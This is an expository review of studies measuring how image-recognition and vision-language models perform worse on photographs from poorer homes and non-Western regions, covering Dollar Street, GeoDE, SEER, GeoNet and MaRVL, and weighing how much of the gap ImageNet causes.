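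### Dollar Street and its labels

Comparing a model's accuracy across countries requires photographs whose country of origin is known. The Swedish foundation Gapminder began collecting such photographs in 2014 for Dollar Street, a project that shows how people live at different incomes. Its photographers approached families directly, often with the help of a local fixer. They spent up to a day in each home and photographed as many as 289 things, from toothbrushes to stoves. The families signed a consent form and were not paid, though a photographer could give them a small present such as a family portrait.

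In 2022, Gaviria Rojas, Diamos and colleagues turned the project into a dataset for computer vision, described in *The Dollar Street Dataset*. It has 38,479 photographs from 404 homes in 63 countries, while earlier studies used a version with 264 homes in 54 countries. Each photograph comes with the household's monthly income, which is an estimate of what each adult consumes, adjusted for local prices. The estimate includes the value of food the family grows and eats. Incomes range from $27 to $19,671, with a median of $685.

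Coverage is uneven, with 4,704 photographs from India, 45 from Canada and none from Australia. Each home has about 95 photographs on average, which share the same rooms, light and photographer. A country with a few hundred photographs may therefore be represented by only three or four families.

Dollar Street labels objects by what they are used for, so a picture of a hand can be labelled "toothbrush" if the family cleans its teeth with a finger. DeVries and colleagues noticed that "refrigerator" included pots and pans that poorer families used to keep things cool. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (Nwatu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of charcoal in a Malawian home, which is labelled "toothpaste".

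To find out how common such cases are, Nwatu and colleagues used AI models to name the object in each photograph and compare the name with the label. On average, 38% of a label's photographs did not match it. This figure is rough because the models may make more mistakes on pictures from poor homes. The researchers also described each label's function, such as "object that provides a place to sleep", and asked 21 people in seven countries whether the description fitted a sample of photographs. They said yes 90% of the time. So the labels often misname an object but usually fit its use, and a model that calls a straw mat a mat is marked wrong if the label is "bed".

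### Translating the labels into ImageNet's categories

To test classifiers limited to ImageNet-1K's categories, Gaviria Rojas and colleagues matched 96 Dollar Street labels to those categories, partly by software and partly by hand. They published the full list in *Dollar Street Dataset NeurIPS 2022 Datasets and Benchmarks Track Submission Supplementary Materials* (2022). Some of the matches are close, such as "wheel barrow" and "wheelbarrow", but others are not:

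| Dollar Street label | ImageNet-1K category |
|---|---|
| home | manufactured home |
| washing clothes/cleaning | washing machine |
| medication | medicine cabinet |
| salt | salt shaker |
| light sources | table lamp |
| everyday shoes | running shoe |
| ceiling | tile roof |

Most of these categories are things that a rich household is more likely to own. If a photograph shows someone washing clothes in a basin, the only answer counted as correct is "washing machine", so a classifier that recognised the basin would be marked wrong.

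Gaviria Rojas and colleagues tested seven types of network that had learned from ImageNet. They divided the photographs into four groups by income and calculated the networks' average top-5 accuracy for each:

| Monthly income | Average top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|
| $27–200 | 18.0% |
| $200–684 | 34.1% |
| $685–1,997 | 44.7% |
| $1,998–19,671 | 57.4% |

Every network did better on each richer group. This is the most direct evidence that ImageNet classifiers do worse on pictures from poor homes, but the 39-point gap combines two problems. A network may fail to recognise an unfamiliar stove, possibly because of the photographs in ImageNet. It may also recognise an object but have no suitable name for it, because ImageNet's list of categories doesn't include one.

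The second problem seems substantial, because the score is low even in the richest homes. Gaviria Rojas and colleagues attribute the low score to the variety of Dollar Street's pictures, which is probably part of the reason. But a network whose answer for "ceiling" is marked correct only if it names a tile roof will score badly at any income.

### Six systems in 2019

DeVries and colleagues had used a more forgiving method three years earlier. They removed abstract labels such as "most loved item" from the smaller version of Dollar Street, which left 20,455 photographs under 117 labels. In February 2019 they ran the photographs through six recognition systems, and people judged whether any of each system's five best answers matched the label. The systems could therefore use their own vocabularies, and a near-synonym could count as correct.

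On average, the six systems were about 10 percentage points less accurate for homes with incomes below $50 a month than for homes with incomes above $3,500, and all six showed the same pattern. They were also about 15 points less accurate for photographs from Somalia or Burkina Faso than for those from the United States, though the paper's introduction gives this difference as 15 to 20 points. The figure for Somalia is uncertain because even the larger 2022 release has only 52 photographs from there, fewer than the average home supplied.

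In one example, all six systems labelled a picture of soap in a Nepalese home "food", with further guesses such as cheese, bread and turmeric. For a picture of soap in a British bathroom, they mostly named the things around it, such as the sink and the tap, though IBM's system suggested "soap dispenser".

Since poor homes are more common in some countries than in others, DeVries and colleagues repeated the analysis on 2,221 photographs from India alone. Accuracy still tended to rise with income, so differences between countries can't fully explain the trend. But each income group had only about 200 photographs, probably from around three homes, so a few unusual families could have affected the result.

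Everyone who judged the answers lived in the United States. DeVries and colleagues looked at examples and considered the effect of this very small. It could still have lowered the scores for photographs from poor homes if the judges were less familiar with the objects there, although they saw each photograph with its label.

The study did not test any model trained on ImageNet alone. Five of the six systems were commercial services from Microsoft, Clarifai, Google, Amazon and IBM, which could have learned from any mixture of public and private pictures. The sixth was a network trained on Tencent ML-Images, a much larger public dataset whose labels overlap with ImageNet's. Later papers have cited the study as if it had measured the effect of ImageNet. *GeoDE* (Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues, 2023), for example, cites it for the geographic skew of web datasets such as ImageNet, then states that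 this skew makes household objects from non-Western regions hard to recognise. That may be true, but the 2019 results show only that widely used systems had this problem, not that ImageNet caused it.

### GeoDE

Ramaswamy and colleagues created GeoDE as a test set with more even coverage. Through the company Appen, they paid more than 4,500 people to take new photographs of 40 kinds of object. The 61,940 pictures are divided almost evenly between six regions and cost $1.08 each. Three or four countries supplied most of the pictures for each region. For Africa these were Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa, and for the Americas they were Argentina, Colombia and Mexico, so GeoDE provides little evidence about the United States.

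The researchers chose objects they expected to look different around the world, which may make the differences larger than a random selection would. Other choices probably make them smaller. Contributors needed a phone with Appen's app, and each object had to be well lit and fill at least a quarter of the picture. GeoDE's labels also name the object itself and not just its purpose. When contributors sent in too few photographs of stoves, the organisers clarified that a stove was "any cooking surface either electric, gas, induction". That definition leaves out wood and charcoal, which are used in many of the poorest kitchens.

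To build an ImageNet classifier for this test, Ramaswamy and colleagues looked up each object in WordNet and took the photographs from its synset and all the synsets below it. They found no match for "backyard" or "toothpaste/toothpowder". They used about 38,000 ImageNet photographs to train only the last layer of a network whose earlier layers had been trained on PASS, a set of unlabelled photographs from Flickr. They also tested CLIP, which had been trained on web images and their captions.

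| Region | Classifier trained on ImageNet photographs | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 69.9% | 85.8% |
| West Asia | 69.4% | 84.0% |
| Americas | 68.6% | 84.4% |
| Southeast Asia | 67.3% | 81.9% |
| East Asia | 63.3% | 79.9% |
| Africa | 62.7% | 78.7% |

The regional gap (the difference between the best and worst region) is about 7 points for both models, although CLIP is much more accurate everywhere. Neither national wealth nor a division into West and non-West accounts for the order of the regions. West Asia, represented mainly by Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Turkey, is almost level with Europe. East Asia scores nearly as low as Africa, although its pictures come mostly from China, Japan and South Korea.

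Regional differences are much larger for some objects than for the average of all 40. CLIP recognised 88% of fences in Europe but only about 60% in Africa and Southeast Asia. Its accuracy for stoves was 95% in the Americas and 67% in East Asia. To see how much of this variation could be chance, the researchers repeatedly shuffled each object's photographs into six random groups. For 31 of the 40 objects, accuracy in at least one real region fell outside the range that contained 95% of the shuffled results. With six regions per object, chance alone would probably produce this result for about ten objects. But 21 objects also had a region outside the 99.9% range, so the regional differences are real for at least half of the 40 objects.

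A low score for an object does not always have a cultural cause. CLIP scored lowest on "dustbin", at 37%, but GeoDE also has a "waste container" category, and the two are easy to confuse in any country. CLIP also tended to mistake medicine for hand soap or toothpaste, according to the Princeton Visual AI Lab, which hosts the dataset. Its mislabelling of houses as "religious buildings" is more clearly regional, since Ramaswamy and colleagues found it particularly in pictures from Asia.

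How much worse a model does in Africa than in Europe can depend heavily on the test set. In *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023) reused the Dollar Street matches and made similar ones for GeoDE, so that any classifier with ImageNet-1K's categories could take both tests. For ResNets, a common family of networks, the average gap between Europe and Africa was 14.5 points on Dollar Street and 5.0 on GeoDE. One would expect a larger gap on Dollar Street, because it includes much poorer homes and labels things by their use.

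### Homes labelled "slum"

Errors can be insulting as well as inconvenient. *Digital Divides in Scene Recognition* (Greene, Josyula and colleagues, 2024) used 1,193 Dollar Street photographs of bathrooms, bedrooms, kitchens and living rooms to test three networks that name places instead of objects. The networks had learned from Places, a collection of scenes gathered through Google, Bing and Flickr. The study therefore doesn't measure the effect of ImageNet, but it shows a similar problem in another collection built from web searches.

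The networks' top-1 accuracy was between 21% and 33%, compared with 53% to 55% on the test pictures from Places. Accuracy was lower for poorer families and for countries that score low on the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy.

Greene and colleagues also identified nine Places categories that would be offensive as descriptions of a home, including "slum", "ruin", "jail cell" and "landfill". A network's five best guesses included at least one of these for 28% of the photographs. Adjusted for family income, the odds of such a label were about seven times as high in the least developed group of countries as in the most developed. The deeper networks were more accurate but gave offensive labels just as often.

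Each list contains five guesses, so a network may have put "slum" fifth, after "kitchen". But the pattern also appeared in 118,690 Airbnb photographs from 219 countries and territories, where offensive labels were about six percentage points more common in the least developed group. The researchers suspect that the training pictures for "slum" and "ruin" resemble ordinary homes in some countries. If so, ImageNet included poor homes, but under a label that their residents might reject, and adding more pictures with the same labels would not help.

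The evidence is weaker within the United States. Only 1.7% of almost 800,000 Airbnb photographs received an offensive label. Greene and colleagues write that such labels were more common in racially diverse counties, but the coefficient in their table is tiny and has the opposite sign.

### More recent models

The gap between rich and poor homes has outlasted both the services that DeVries and colleagues tested in 2019 and the first ImageNet networks. *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023) found it in networks of many designs, and *Bridging the Digital Divide* (2023) found it in CLIP. *DINOv2* (2023) reported a difference of 31.7 points between high-income and low-income homes on Dollar Street for the model of the same name, which was trained on images without labels.

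Google's SigLIP 2, released in 2025, learned to match pictures with text in many languages. In a zero-shot test, such a model picks the name that best fits a picture from a list, without any training on those particular categories. *SigLIP 2* (2025) reports that the largest difference in accuracy between income levels on Dollar Street was 28 to 33 points, depending on the version. This gap was only 0.2 to 1.6 points smaller than that of the previous SigLIP at the same size and image resolution.

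Some of this gap comes from the labels. Nwatu and colleagues used CLIP to find the photographs that fitted each Dollar Street label, and compared its success in the richer and poorer halves of the dataset. When they replaced the label with a description of the object's function, the difference between the two halves shrank by a median of 6 points. For SigLIP 2 the reduction was 11 points. However, CLIP found fewer of the right photographs overall with the descriptions, partly because it matched them to the wrong objects. For an object that cleans dishes, it returned pictures of dishes and cutlery.

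A result from September 2026 suggests that better models are not closing the gap. *STAMP* (2026) tests a way to predict how well a model will do on unfamiliar pictures, using 1,600 photographs from Dollar Street. The models that the method rated highest were more accurate at all incomes by roughly the same proportion, so they gained more percentage points on photographs from richer homes. For example, if accuracy rises by a tenth in both groups, from 60% to 66% and from 40% to 44%, the gap grows from 20 points to 22. The sample covered only incomes from $210 to $1,841 a month, which excludes the poorest and richest quarters of Dollar Street, so the gap across all homes is probably larger.

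Much of the regional evidence on chatbots that accept pictures, and on models that generate them, concerns tasks other than naming objects. Some studies test whether models can work out where a photograph was taken, and a model could do badly at this yet still recognise the objects in the picture. *AI Sees Your Location, But With A Bias Toward The Wealthy World* (2025) tested whether four models, including GPT-4o and Gemini, could name the city in a street photograph. They were right for 56.5% of the pictures from a group of mostly Western countries and 37.4% of those from Africa. The difference was 26.8 percentage points for GPT-4o and 9.7 for Gemini. *TimeSpot* (2026), which tests whether models can work out both where and when a photograph was taken, found that GPT-5-mini and a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash did consistently well in Western Europe. It attributes some of the region's advantage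 to models' reliance on text and symbols, such as street signs.

*Are Video Generation Models Geographically Fair?* (2026) found no such pattern in video generation. People rated how faithfully a model depicted tourist attractions, and the average scores were 3.00 for Africa, 3.02 for Europe and 2.93 for Asia. The Americas scored highest of the larger groups, at 3.62. But the sample had only eight African attractions, against 249 European ones, and the study treated any difference of less than a full point as negligible. Famous landmarks are also among the most photographed things in any country, so a model may depict them well and still depict everyday scenes, such as local kitchens, poorly.

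## How much of the gap is caused by ImageNet?

ImageNet has few photographs from Africa, and models trained on it do worse on photographs from Africa. The shortage may not fully explain the gap, because models that never trained on ImageNet have similar gaps, and kitchens in Burkina Faso and Sweden differ in ways other than how often they appear in training sets. In the closest available comparison, pretraining on other photographs narrowed the performance gap between photographs of rich and poor homes by about a tenth, and it is unclear how much of that was due to where the pretraining photographs came from.

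### Rival explanations

Critics of ImageNet usually point to a shortage of training pictures. A network trained on thousands of gas stoves and a handful of charcoal ones may fail on charcoal stoves, and more pictures of them should help. But the objects in poor homes may also be harder for any network to recognise, because they vary more or serve several purposes. Labels could also cause errors if people in different places mean different things by "sofa", or if a dataset labels a straw mat "bed". Poor homes may be darker, or their photographs less sharp. Networks also have general weaknesses, such as relying too much on surface texture, which may cause more errors on some kinds of picture than on others.

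These explanations overlap. DeVries and colleagues attributed the drop in accuracy mainly to objects that look different, such as dish soap, and to objects in different settings, such as toothbrushes outside bathrooms. Differences in setting also involve the training data, because a toothbrush in a kitchen is unusual only compared with training pictures that show toothbrushes in bathrooms. One way to test the role of the training pictures is to change them and nothing else.

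### A billion Instagram photographs

Goyal, Duval and colleagues (2022), in *Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images*, came close to such a test. They compared two networks of the same design, one trained on ImageNet-1K with its labels and the other, called SEER, on a billion public Instagram photographs without labels. SEER learned to assign different crops of a picture to the same cluster. Because it could not name objects, the researchers fine-tuned both networks on the same 127,000 photographs from ImageNet-21K, covering 108 concepts, and then tested them on Dollar Street. The table shows top-5 accuracy, averaged so that each household counts equally, and the gaps calculated from it. Low-income households live on up to about $90 a month and high-income ones on more than about $1,700.

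| Pretraining | Low income | High income | Income gap | Africa | Europe | Regional gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K, with labels | 48.3% | 77.9% | 29.6 | 54.2% | 76.2% | 22.0 |
| Instagram, same network design | 59.5% | 86.0% | 26.5 | 66.0% | 84.6% | 18.6 |
| Instagram, 10-billion-parameter network | 59.7% | 86.6% | 26.9 | 65.9% | 85.6% | 19.7 |

The paper emphasises that accuracy improved most for poor homes, by 23% against 10% for rich ones, but these are relative gains. In percentage points, poor homes gained 11.2 and rich homes 8.1, so the gap shrank by only 3.1 points. The relative gain is larger for poor homes partly because they started lower. If both groups had gained 8.1 points, the gap would have stayed the same, but the relative gain would still have been 17% for poor homes and 10% for rich ones. The error rate fell proportionally more for rich homes, by 37% against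 22% for poor ones.

Even the 3.1 points may not be due to the change of photographs. The Instagram collection was almost 800 times as large as ImageNet-1K, and the network learned from it by a different method. Either difference could have narrowed the gap. The fine-tuning could have widened it, since both networks finished their training on ImageNet photographs. If those photographs over-represent rich homes, fine-tuning on them may have brought back some of the bias that pretraining on Instagram had removed.

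The Instagram photographs came from 192 countries, but the researchers left out the European Union to comply with its privacy law. Accuracy was still highest in Europe, so a region's accuracy must depend on more than its share of the pretraining photographs. Homes elsewhere may look similar to European ones, and the fine-tuning photographs may have included European homes.

### Equal numbers of photographs

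Goyal, Romero-Soriano and colleagues (2022) separated some of these influences in *Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors*. They compared networks of the same design, trained without labels on either ImageNet-1K or random samples of 1 million, 32 million and 1 billion Instagram photographs. With about a million photographs each, the ImageNet network did slightly better on Dollar Street, and they concluded that ImageNet is "not a worse data domain than Instagram for this task". The large improvement came when the Instagram sample grew from 32 million to 1 billion photographs.

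Training on the same ImageNet photographs without their labels also raised accuracy for every income group and region, compared with the usual training with labels. The relative gains were largest for the poorest homes. Some of SEER's advantage in the first comparison therefore probably came from the training method.

This is evidence that ImageNet's photographs aren't unusually harmful, but their geography could still have an effect. ImageNet's pictures tend to show an object clearly, while people post all sorts of things on Instagram, and this advantage could outweigh a geographic disadvantage. The two versions of the training method also had different settings, one tuned for ImageNet and the other for much larger sets of Instagram pictures. The researchers tested only one network in each set-up and published the results as charts, so a small difference between two networks could be chance.

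### Income or geography

Dollar Street's poor homes are mostly in Africa, and none are in Europe, so a difference between the two regions may be due to income. Goyal, Romero-Soriano and colleagues counted the homes in each group, which allows a rough check. The last column of the table shows the accuracy each region would have if the ImageNet network did equally well on all homes in the same income group.

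| Region | Low-income homes | Middle-income homes | High-income homes | Measured accuracy | Expected from income alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 37 | 23 | 3 | 54.2% | 56.6% |
| Asia | 20 | 111 | 17 | 65.3% | 65.9% |
| Americas | 5 | 26 | 13 | 70.7% | 68.2% |
| Europe | 0 | 17 | 17 | 76.2% | 72.6% |

If accuracy depended only on income, the gap between Europe and Africa would be about 16 points, compared with the 22 measured. If it depended only on region, the gap between rich and poor homes would be about 11 points, compared with the 29.6 measured. Income therefore predicts accuracy better than region does. The calculation can't separate the two completely, because more than half of the low-income homes are African, and any problem specific to Africa would also lower the average for that income group.

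Geography itself seems to matter. The contributors to GeoDE all had smartphones, but Ramaswamy and colleagues still found that models did best on photographs from Europe and worst on those from Africa.

Shankar and colleagues counted ImageNet's photographs by country, not by income. A shortage of Indian photographs might explain low accuracy in India, but it wouldn't by itself explain why DeVries and colleagues found that accuracy within India tended to rise with income. For that, ImageNet's few Indian photographs would also have to show mostly richer homes, which is plausible, but a count by country can't confirm it.

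### What makes photographs from poor homes difficult

For *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies*, Gustafson, Richards and colleagues hired ten annotators from South-East Asia to examine about 14,000 Dollar Street photographs. The annotators compared each photograph with three typical ones for the same label and marked which of 16 factors made it different, such as background, colour or the object's pose.

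Most factors were about equally common at all incomes, but the annotators marked texture in 10.2% of photographs from low-income homes, 4.2% from middle-income homes and 2.0% from high-income homes. Roofs, ceilings and floors differed greatly between rich and poor homes, while pens and phones hardly differed. Accuracy dropped three times as much for the quarter of labels that varied most with income as for the quarter that varied least.

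To find out which factors were associated with mistakes, the researchers calculated an error ratio:

error ratio = [P(factor | error) − P(factor)] / P(factor)

The ratio measures how much more common a factor is among the photographs a model got wrong than among all the photographs. A ratio of 0 means that the factor is equally common in both groups. For CLIP, the ratio for texture was 0.88, so texture was 1.88 times as common among its errors as among all the photographs. In low-income homes, the ratio was 1.7 for texture, 1.2 for occlusion (something hiding part of the object) and 0.9 for darker lighting. In high-income homes, the factor most associated with errors was small objects.

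Texture can explain only part of the gap. CLIP was 25.7 points less accurate for low-income homes than for high-income ones. Even if texture had caused an error in every low-income photograph marked with it, correcting them all would have raised accuracy for low-income homes by only 10.2 points.

The researchers also compared a standard ImageNet-1K network with one trained to rely less on texture. On the low-income photographs marked with texture, top-5 accuracy rose from 25.2% to 29.3%. Those photographs are about a tenth of the low-income set, so the gain adds only about 0.4 points to accuracy on the whole set. A change in training can therefore help a little, even without new photographs of poor homes.

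ImageNet's role is harder to judge because the study's "typical" photographs were mostly those that a network trained on ImageNet-21K had classified correctly with the most confidence. A photograph could therefore count as unusual because it differed from the pictures that this network classified confidently, and one would expect ImageNet networks to make more mistakes on it. This can't fully explain the results for CLIP, which had similar weaknesses but was trained on a different collection.

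### Class size, image quality and disputed labels

Gustafson and colleagues also checked three other explanations. They first compared each model's accuracy with the number of ImageNet-21K pictures for each label. The correlations were weak, between 0.10 and 0.22, so class size accounted for at most 5% of the variation in accuracy. This is evidence that a simple shortage of stove pictures is not the main problem. But the check can't rule out geographic bias in the photographs, because the size of a class doesn't show where its pictures come from. If ImageNet had 1,500 pictures of stoves, all from American kitchens, a network trained on them might still fail to recognize a charcoal stove in Malawi.

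Image quality had almost no correlation with accuracy either, but the researchers measured it in dots per inch, which doesn't capture blur or poor light. Their annotations linked darker lighting to errors in poor homes, so lighting may still contribute to the gap.

To check the labels, they showed people in several countries the 18.1% of photographs whose label the first annotators had rejected. People from the region where a photograph was taken rejected its label 49.1% of the time, compared with 46.8% for people from elsewhere. If the labels had reflected local meanings, local people should have accepted them more often. Different regional meanings therefore seem to explain little of the gap.

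The labels may still be misleading, since even people from the same region rejected them about half the time. Disagreement was highest for toilet paper (88%), refrigerators (84%) and toothbrushes (79%), which fits Dollar Street's practice of labelling things by their use. If most of the disputed photographs came from poor homes, the labels would lower a model's measured accuracy on photographs from those homes, regardless of which pictures it was trained on.

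### Changing where the training pictures come from

The most direct evidence that geography matters comes from training similar networks on pictures from different places. For *GeoNet*, Kalluri, Xu and Chandraker (2023) collected Flickr photographs of 600 ImageNet concepts and divided them by their coordinates into American and Asian sets. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on each set and tested both networks on new photographs from both places.

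| Training photographs | Top-1 accuracy on US photographs | Top-1 accuracy on Asian photographs |
|---|---|---|
| United States (154,908) | 56.4% | 37.0% |
| Asia (68,722) | 40.4% | 60.4% |

On the Asian photographs, the network trained on Asian pictures was 23 points more accurate than the one trained on American pictures, although it had fewer than half as many training pictures. On the American photographs, the American network was 16 points more accurate. Each comparison tests both networks on the same photographs, so the differences can't be explained by one region's pictures being harder to recognise.

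Kalluri and colleagues describe three ways in which pictures can differ between places. The same object may appear against a different background, as when an animal lives in a different landscape. The object itself may have a different design, or some kinds of object may be more common. To reduce the effect of the last difference, they used similar numbers of pictures for each category and dropped the categories with too few. The American network's accuracy had been 19.4 points lower on Asian photographs than on American ones, and this change reduced the gap to 15.4 points. They attribute the remaining gap to backgrounds and designs.

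These results don't apply directly to poor homes. The pictures include animals and plants, and most of the Asian ones come from Japan, India, South Korea, China and Taiwan. Some of each network's advantage on its own region could also come from photographs by the same Flickr users, although the researchers removed near-duplicates. Both networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, so the experiment tests the effect of the fine-tuning pictures, not of ImageNet.

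It does, however, affect how to interpret the SEER comparison. Kalluri and colleagues also tested models pretrained on much larger collections, including CLIP and a model trained on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures. When fine-tuned on American photographs, these models still did worse on Asian photographs than when fine-tuned on Asian ones. Fine-tuning SEER on ImageNet could therefore have hidden some of the benefit of pretraining it on Instagram photographs.

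In *OT on the Map*, Zhang, Betti and colleagues (2026) extended this kind of test to many countries. They fine-tuned a network on one country's pictures, tested it on another's, and compared it with a network trained on the second country's pictures. They measured the loss relative to the local network's score, so if the local network scored 60% and the foreign one 48%, the loss would be 20%. For Flickr photographs from 62 countries, the loss tended to be larger when the two countries' pictures looked less alike, with a rank correlation of 0.71. For GeoDE, the correlation was only 0.34. GeoDE's contributors photographed the same 40 kinds of object under the same instructions, which may have removed some of the differences found on Flickr.

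In another experiment, the researchers kept the number of training pictures at 2,000 and changed only the countries they came from. In tests on China, Brazil and the United States, pictures from countries chosen for their similarity gave better results than pictures from randomly chosen countries. Using pictures from more countries improved results for China, made little difference for Brazil and lowered accuracy for the United States. The countries' pictures may have differed in which categories they showed, so differences in how the objects looked may not fully explain these results.

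*No Filter* (Pouget, Beyer and colleagues, 2024) tested how a related change affects the income gap. The researchers trained three SigLIP models on web pictures with English captions only, and three on web pictures with captions from around the world that software had translated into English. All six models had the same design, and each was trained on 10 billion picture-caption pairs. On Dollar Street, the gap between the poorest and richest groups was 32.5 points with English-only training and 27.4 with worldwide training, a reduction of 5.1 points, or about a sixth. Worldwide training lowered accuracy for North America and Europe but raised it for Africa and South America.

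Language is only a rough substitute for geography, because people in Lagos also write captions in English and a Spanish caption may describe a street in Madrid. Translation also mattered, as overall accuracy on Dollar Street was 48.5% with English captions and 50.0% with translated worldwide captions, but only 48.8% when the worldwide captions stayed in their original languages. The test used English names for the objects, so a model trained on untranslated captions may have learned from the additional pictures without connecting them to the right English words. Worldwide web pictures are also far from evenly distributed, so a more balanced collection might narrow the gap further.

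### ImageNet's share

Measuring ImageNet's share of the gap properly would require two collections with the same categories and number of pictures, differing only in the places and incomes they represent. Researchers would have to train the same kind of network on each by the same method, without adding ImageNet photographs later. Each of the experiments above meets only some of these conditions. In February 2026, Basu and colleagues still described the composition of training data as "a potential factor" in models' geographic disparities.

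Crediting the whole change in the SEER comparison to the replacement of ImageNet's photographs would make them responsible for 3.1 of the 29.6 points, or about 10% of the gap. This estimate could be too high, because the Instagram network had far more pictures and a different training method, and ImageNet did no worse when the number of pictures was equal. It could also be too low, because both networks finished their training on ImageNet. The evidence therefore doesn't support any particular percentage for the photographs' share of the gap.

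It is more certain that ImageNet is not the only cause. The gap remains large in CLIP and SigLIP, which were trained on other collections of web pictures with their own geographic biases. ImageNet's photographs may therefore be one example of a wider problem with pictures from the web. ImageNet's list of categories can also add to the measured gap, for example when "washing machine" is the only answer counted as correct for a photograph of clothes being washed in a basin.

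## What changes when native speakers choose the concepts and pictures?

In 2021, native speakers of five languages chose the concepts and pictures for a dataset called MaRVL. The multilingual models of the time answered about 73% of the items correctly on a similar English test, but only about 55% on MaRVL, where guessing gives 50%. Part of the drop came from the languages and part from the unfamiliar concepts and pictures. By 2024 the best commercial models did as well on MaRVL as in English, though newer tests still show large differences between countries.

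### Building MaRVL

Liu and colleagues picked Indonesian, Swahili, Tamil, Turkish and Mandarin Chinese, which belong to five language families. To keep the collections comparable, they started from 18 subject areas, such as birds, clothing, sport and religion, taken from a database of vocabulary from around the world. Native speakers chose the concepts within each area.

For each language, five native speakers named 5 to 10 concepts per area, with a link to the Wikipedia page if there was one. The concepts had to be common or representative among speakers of the language, and preferably physical. The researchers kept the five most popular concepts in each area (more if there was a tie), as long as at least two people had named them. This gave 86 to 96 concepts per language. Of these, 72% were named by at least three of the five speakers.

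Two native speakers per language then searched the web for 12 photographs of each concept. They looked for pictures typical of what speakers of their language see, and for fairly complex ones, such as several objects together or an object in use. The researchers dropped concepts with fewer than eight usable pictures, which left 429 of the original 454.

This procedure also changed the pictures of things that every culture knows. The players and courts in the basketball photographs differ between the five languages. One of the Tamil pictures for "ink" shows a finger with the mark voters receive at a polling station. WordNet has a synset for ink, so here the speakers changed the typical example and not the list of concepts.

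### Two photographs of bull-taming

In MaRVL, a model receives two photographs and a caption in the speakers' language, and has to classify the caption as true or false rather than name an object. Liu and colleagues took this format from NLVR2, an English dataset.

One Tamil pair of photographs shows *jallikattu*, a bull-taming sport that is part of a festival in southern India. According to the caption, which is true, more than two players in yellow shirts are taming a bull in one of the photographs. To confirm this, a model has to connect the Tamil words with the scene, find the players, check their shirts and count the players in yellow. A wrong answer doesn't show which step failed, because a model that knows the sport well could still miscount.

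Professional translators looked at four random pairs of photographs of one concept and wrote a caption that was true of two pairs and false of the other two. A model that ignores the pictures and gives each caption a single answer will be right half the time. Other native speakers checked the answers. On a final sample of 200 items per language, new validators agreed with the caption writers 96% of the time.

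### Concepts missing from WordNet

WordNet had no synset for 21.1% of the concepts. The share was 8.0% for Swahili, 18.8% for Indonesian, 21.1% for Turkish, 27.7% for Mandarin and 30.2% for Tamil. The missing concepts include Turkish oil wrestling and the *siheyuan*, a Chinese house built around a courtyard.

ImageNet must therefore lack at least a fifth of MaRVL's concepts. It probably lacks more, because most WordNet nouns never became ImageNet categories. English may still have words for the concepts WordNet lacks. WordNet also has no entry for "dosa", for example, though English speakers who eat the dish use that word.

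Swahili has about 7 missing concepts and Tamil has 26. The request for Wikipedia links may have steered Swahili speakers, whose Wikipedia is small, toward internationally known concepts, so the difference doesn't show that life in Dar es Salaam is closer to life in New Jersey than life in Chennai is.

### Scores close to guessing

Liu and colleagues built two multilingual models, mUNITER and xUNITER. They trained both on 2.77 million web pictures with English captions and on Wikipedia text, without pictures, in 104 languages. They then fine-tuned the models on NLVR2 in English and tested them on MaRVL without fine-tuning them in its five languages. mUNITER's accuracy was 73.2% on NLVR2 and 54.0% on MaRVL, and xUNITER's was 72.8% and 56.1%.

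A stricter measure, consistency, is the share of captions for which a model judges every pair of photographs correctly. With four pairs per caption, random guessing would give a consistency of 6.25%. The models' consistency was 5.7% and 7.3% on MaRVL, compared with more than 35% on NLVR2.

The models did about equally badly on almost every subject, even though food and religion vary more between cultures than animals do. Scores this low hide differences between subjects, because a model that is close to guessing throughout has little room to do worse on the unfamiliar ones.

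### Separating language from concepts

A model could fail on the Mandarin part of MaRVL because it can't read Mandarin well enough or doesn't recognise what the pictures show. To separate these causes, Liu and colleagues had people translate the Mandarin captions into English and 250 NLVR2 captions, covering 1,000 items, into Mandarin. The table shows the average accuracy of mUNITER and xUNITER for each combination.

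| Concepts and pictures | Captions in English | Captions in Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| NLVR2 | 72.6% | 56.7% |
| MaRVL, chosen by Mandarin speakers | 62.9% | 55.9% |

With English captions, replacing NLVR2's concepts and pictures with MaRVL's lowered scores by about 10 points. Scores fell about as much for five other models, which worked only in English. Keeping NLVR2's pictures but changing the captions from English to Mandarin lowered scores by 16 points.

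Added together, the two losses would have taken the models from 72.6% to below 50%, but the actual result was 55.9%, because accuracy can't fall much below guessing. For the same reason, changing the concepts seems to lower accuracy very little when the captions are in Mandarin. The experiment therefore shows that language and concepts each cause errors, but not how much of the whole drop is due to each. Liu and colleagues attribute the largest share of errors to unfamiliar concepts. That is reasonable for captions in English, but when the captions were in Mandarin, the language was at least as much of a problem.

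When the researchers machine-translated NLVR2's training captions into Mandarin and trained the models on them, accuracy on the Mandarin part of MaRVL rose to about 62%, still well below the English score.

### ImageNet's part in the 10 points

This comparison is closer to ImageNet than most because NLVR2 takes its concepts from ImageNet-1K. *What Is Missing in Multilingual Visual Reasoning and How to Fix It* (Song, Khanuja and Neubig, 2024) reports that NLVR2 used ImageNet synsets to generate search queries and took new photographs from Google Images. The 10-point drop is therefore roughly the effect of moving from ImageNet's concepts to ones that Mandarin speakers consider common.

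The accuracy that models lose on MaRVL doesn't measure the harm ImageNet does, because the models had also learned from millions of English web captions, which have a geographic skew of their own. The models had also been trained on NLVR2, and models often lose accuracy on any new test, even one from the same culture. A sixth collection, in which English speakers chose concepts and pictures by the same procedure, would have been a useful control. If the models had lost 8 points on that too, little of the loss would be cultural. MaRVL has no English part, so how much of the loss is cultural remains unknown.

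Later results suggest that practice matters a great deal. Song and colleagues tested mBLIP, a multilingual model, before and after fine-tuning it on NLVR2:

| | NLVR2 (English) | MaRVL | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.2% | 96.0% | −0.2 |
| GPT-4V | 81.4% | 82.1% | +0.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76.4% | 72.0% | −4.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 81.5% | 66.2% | −15.3 |
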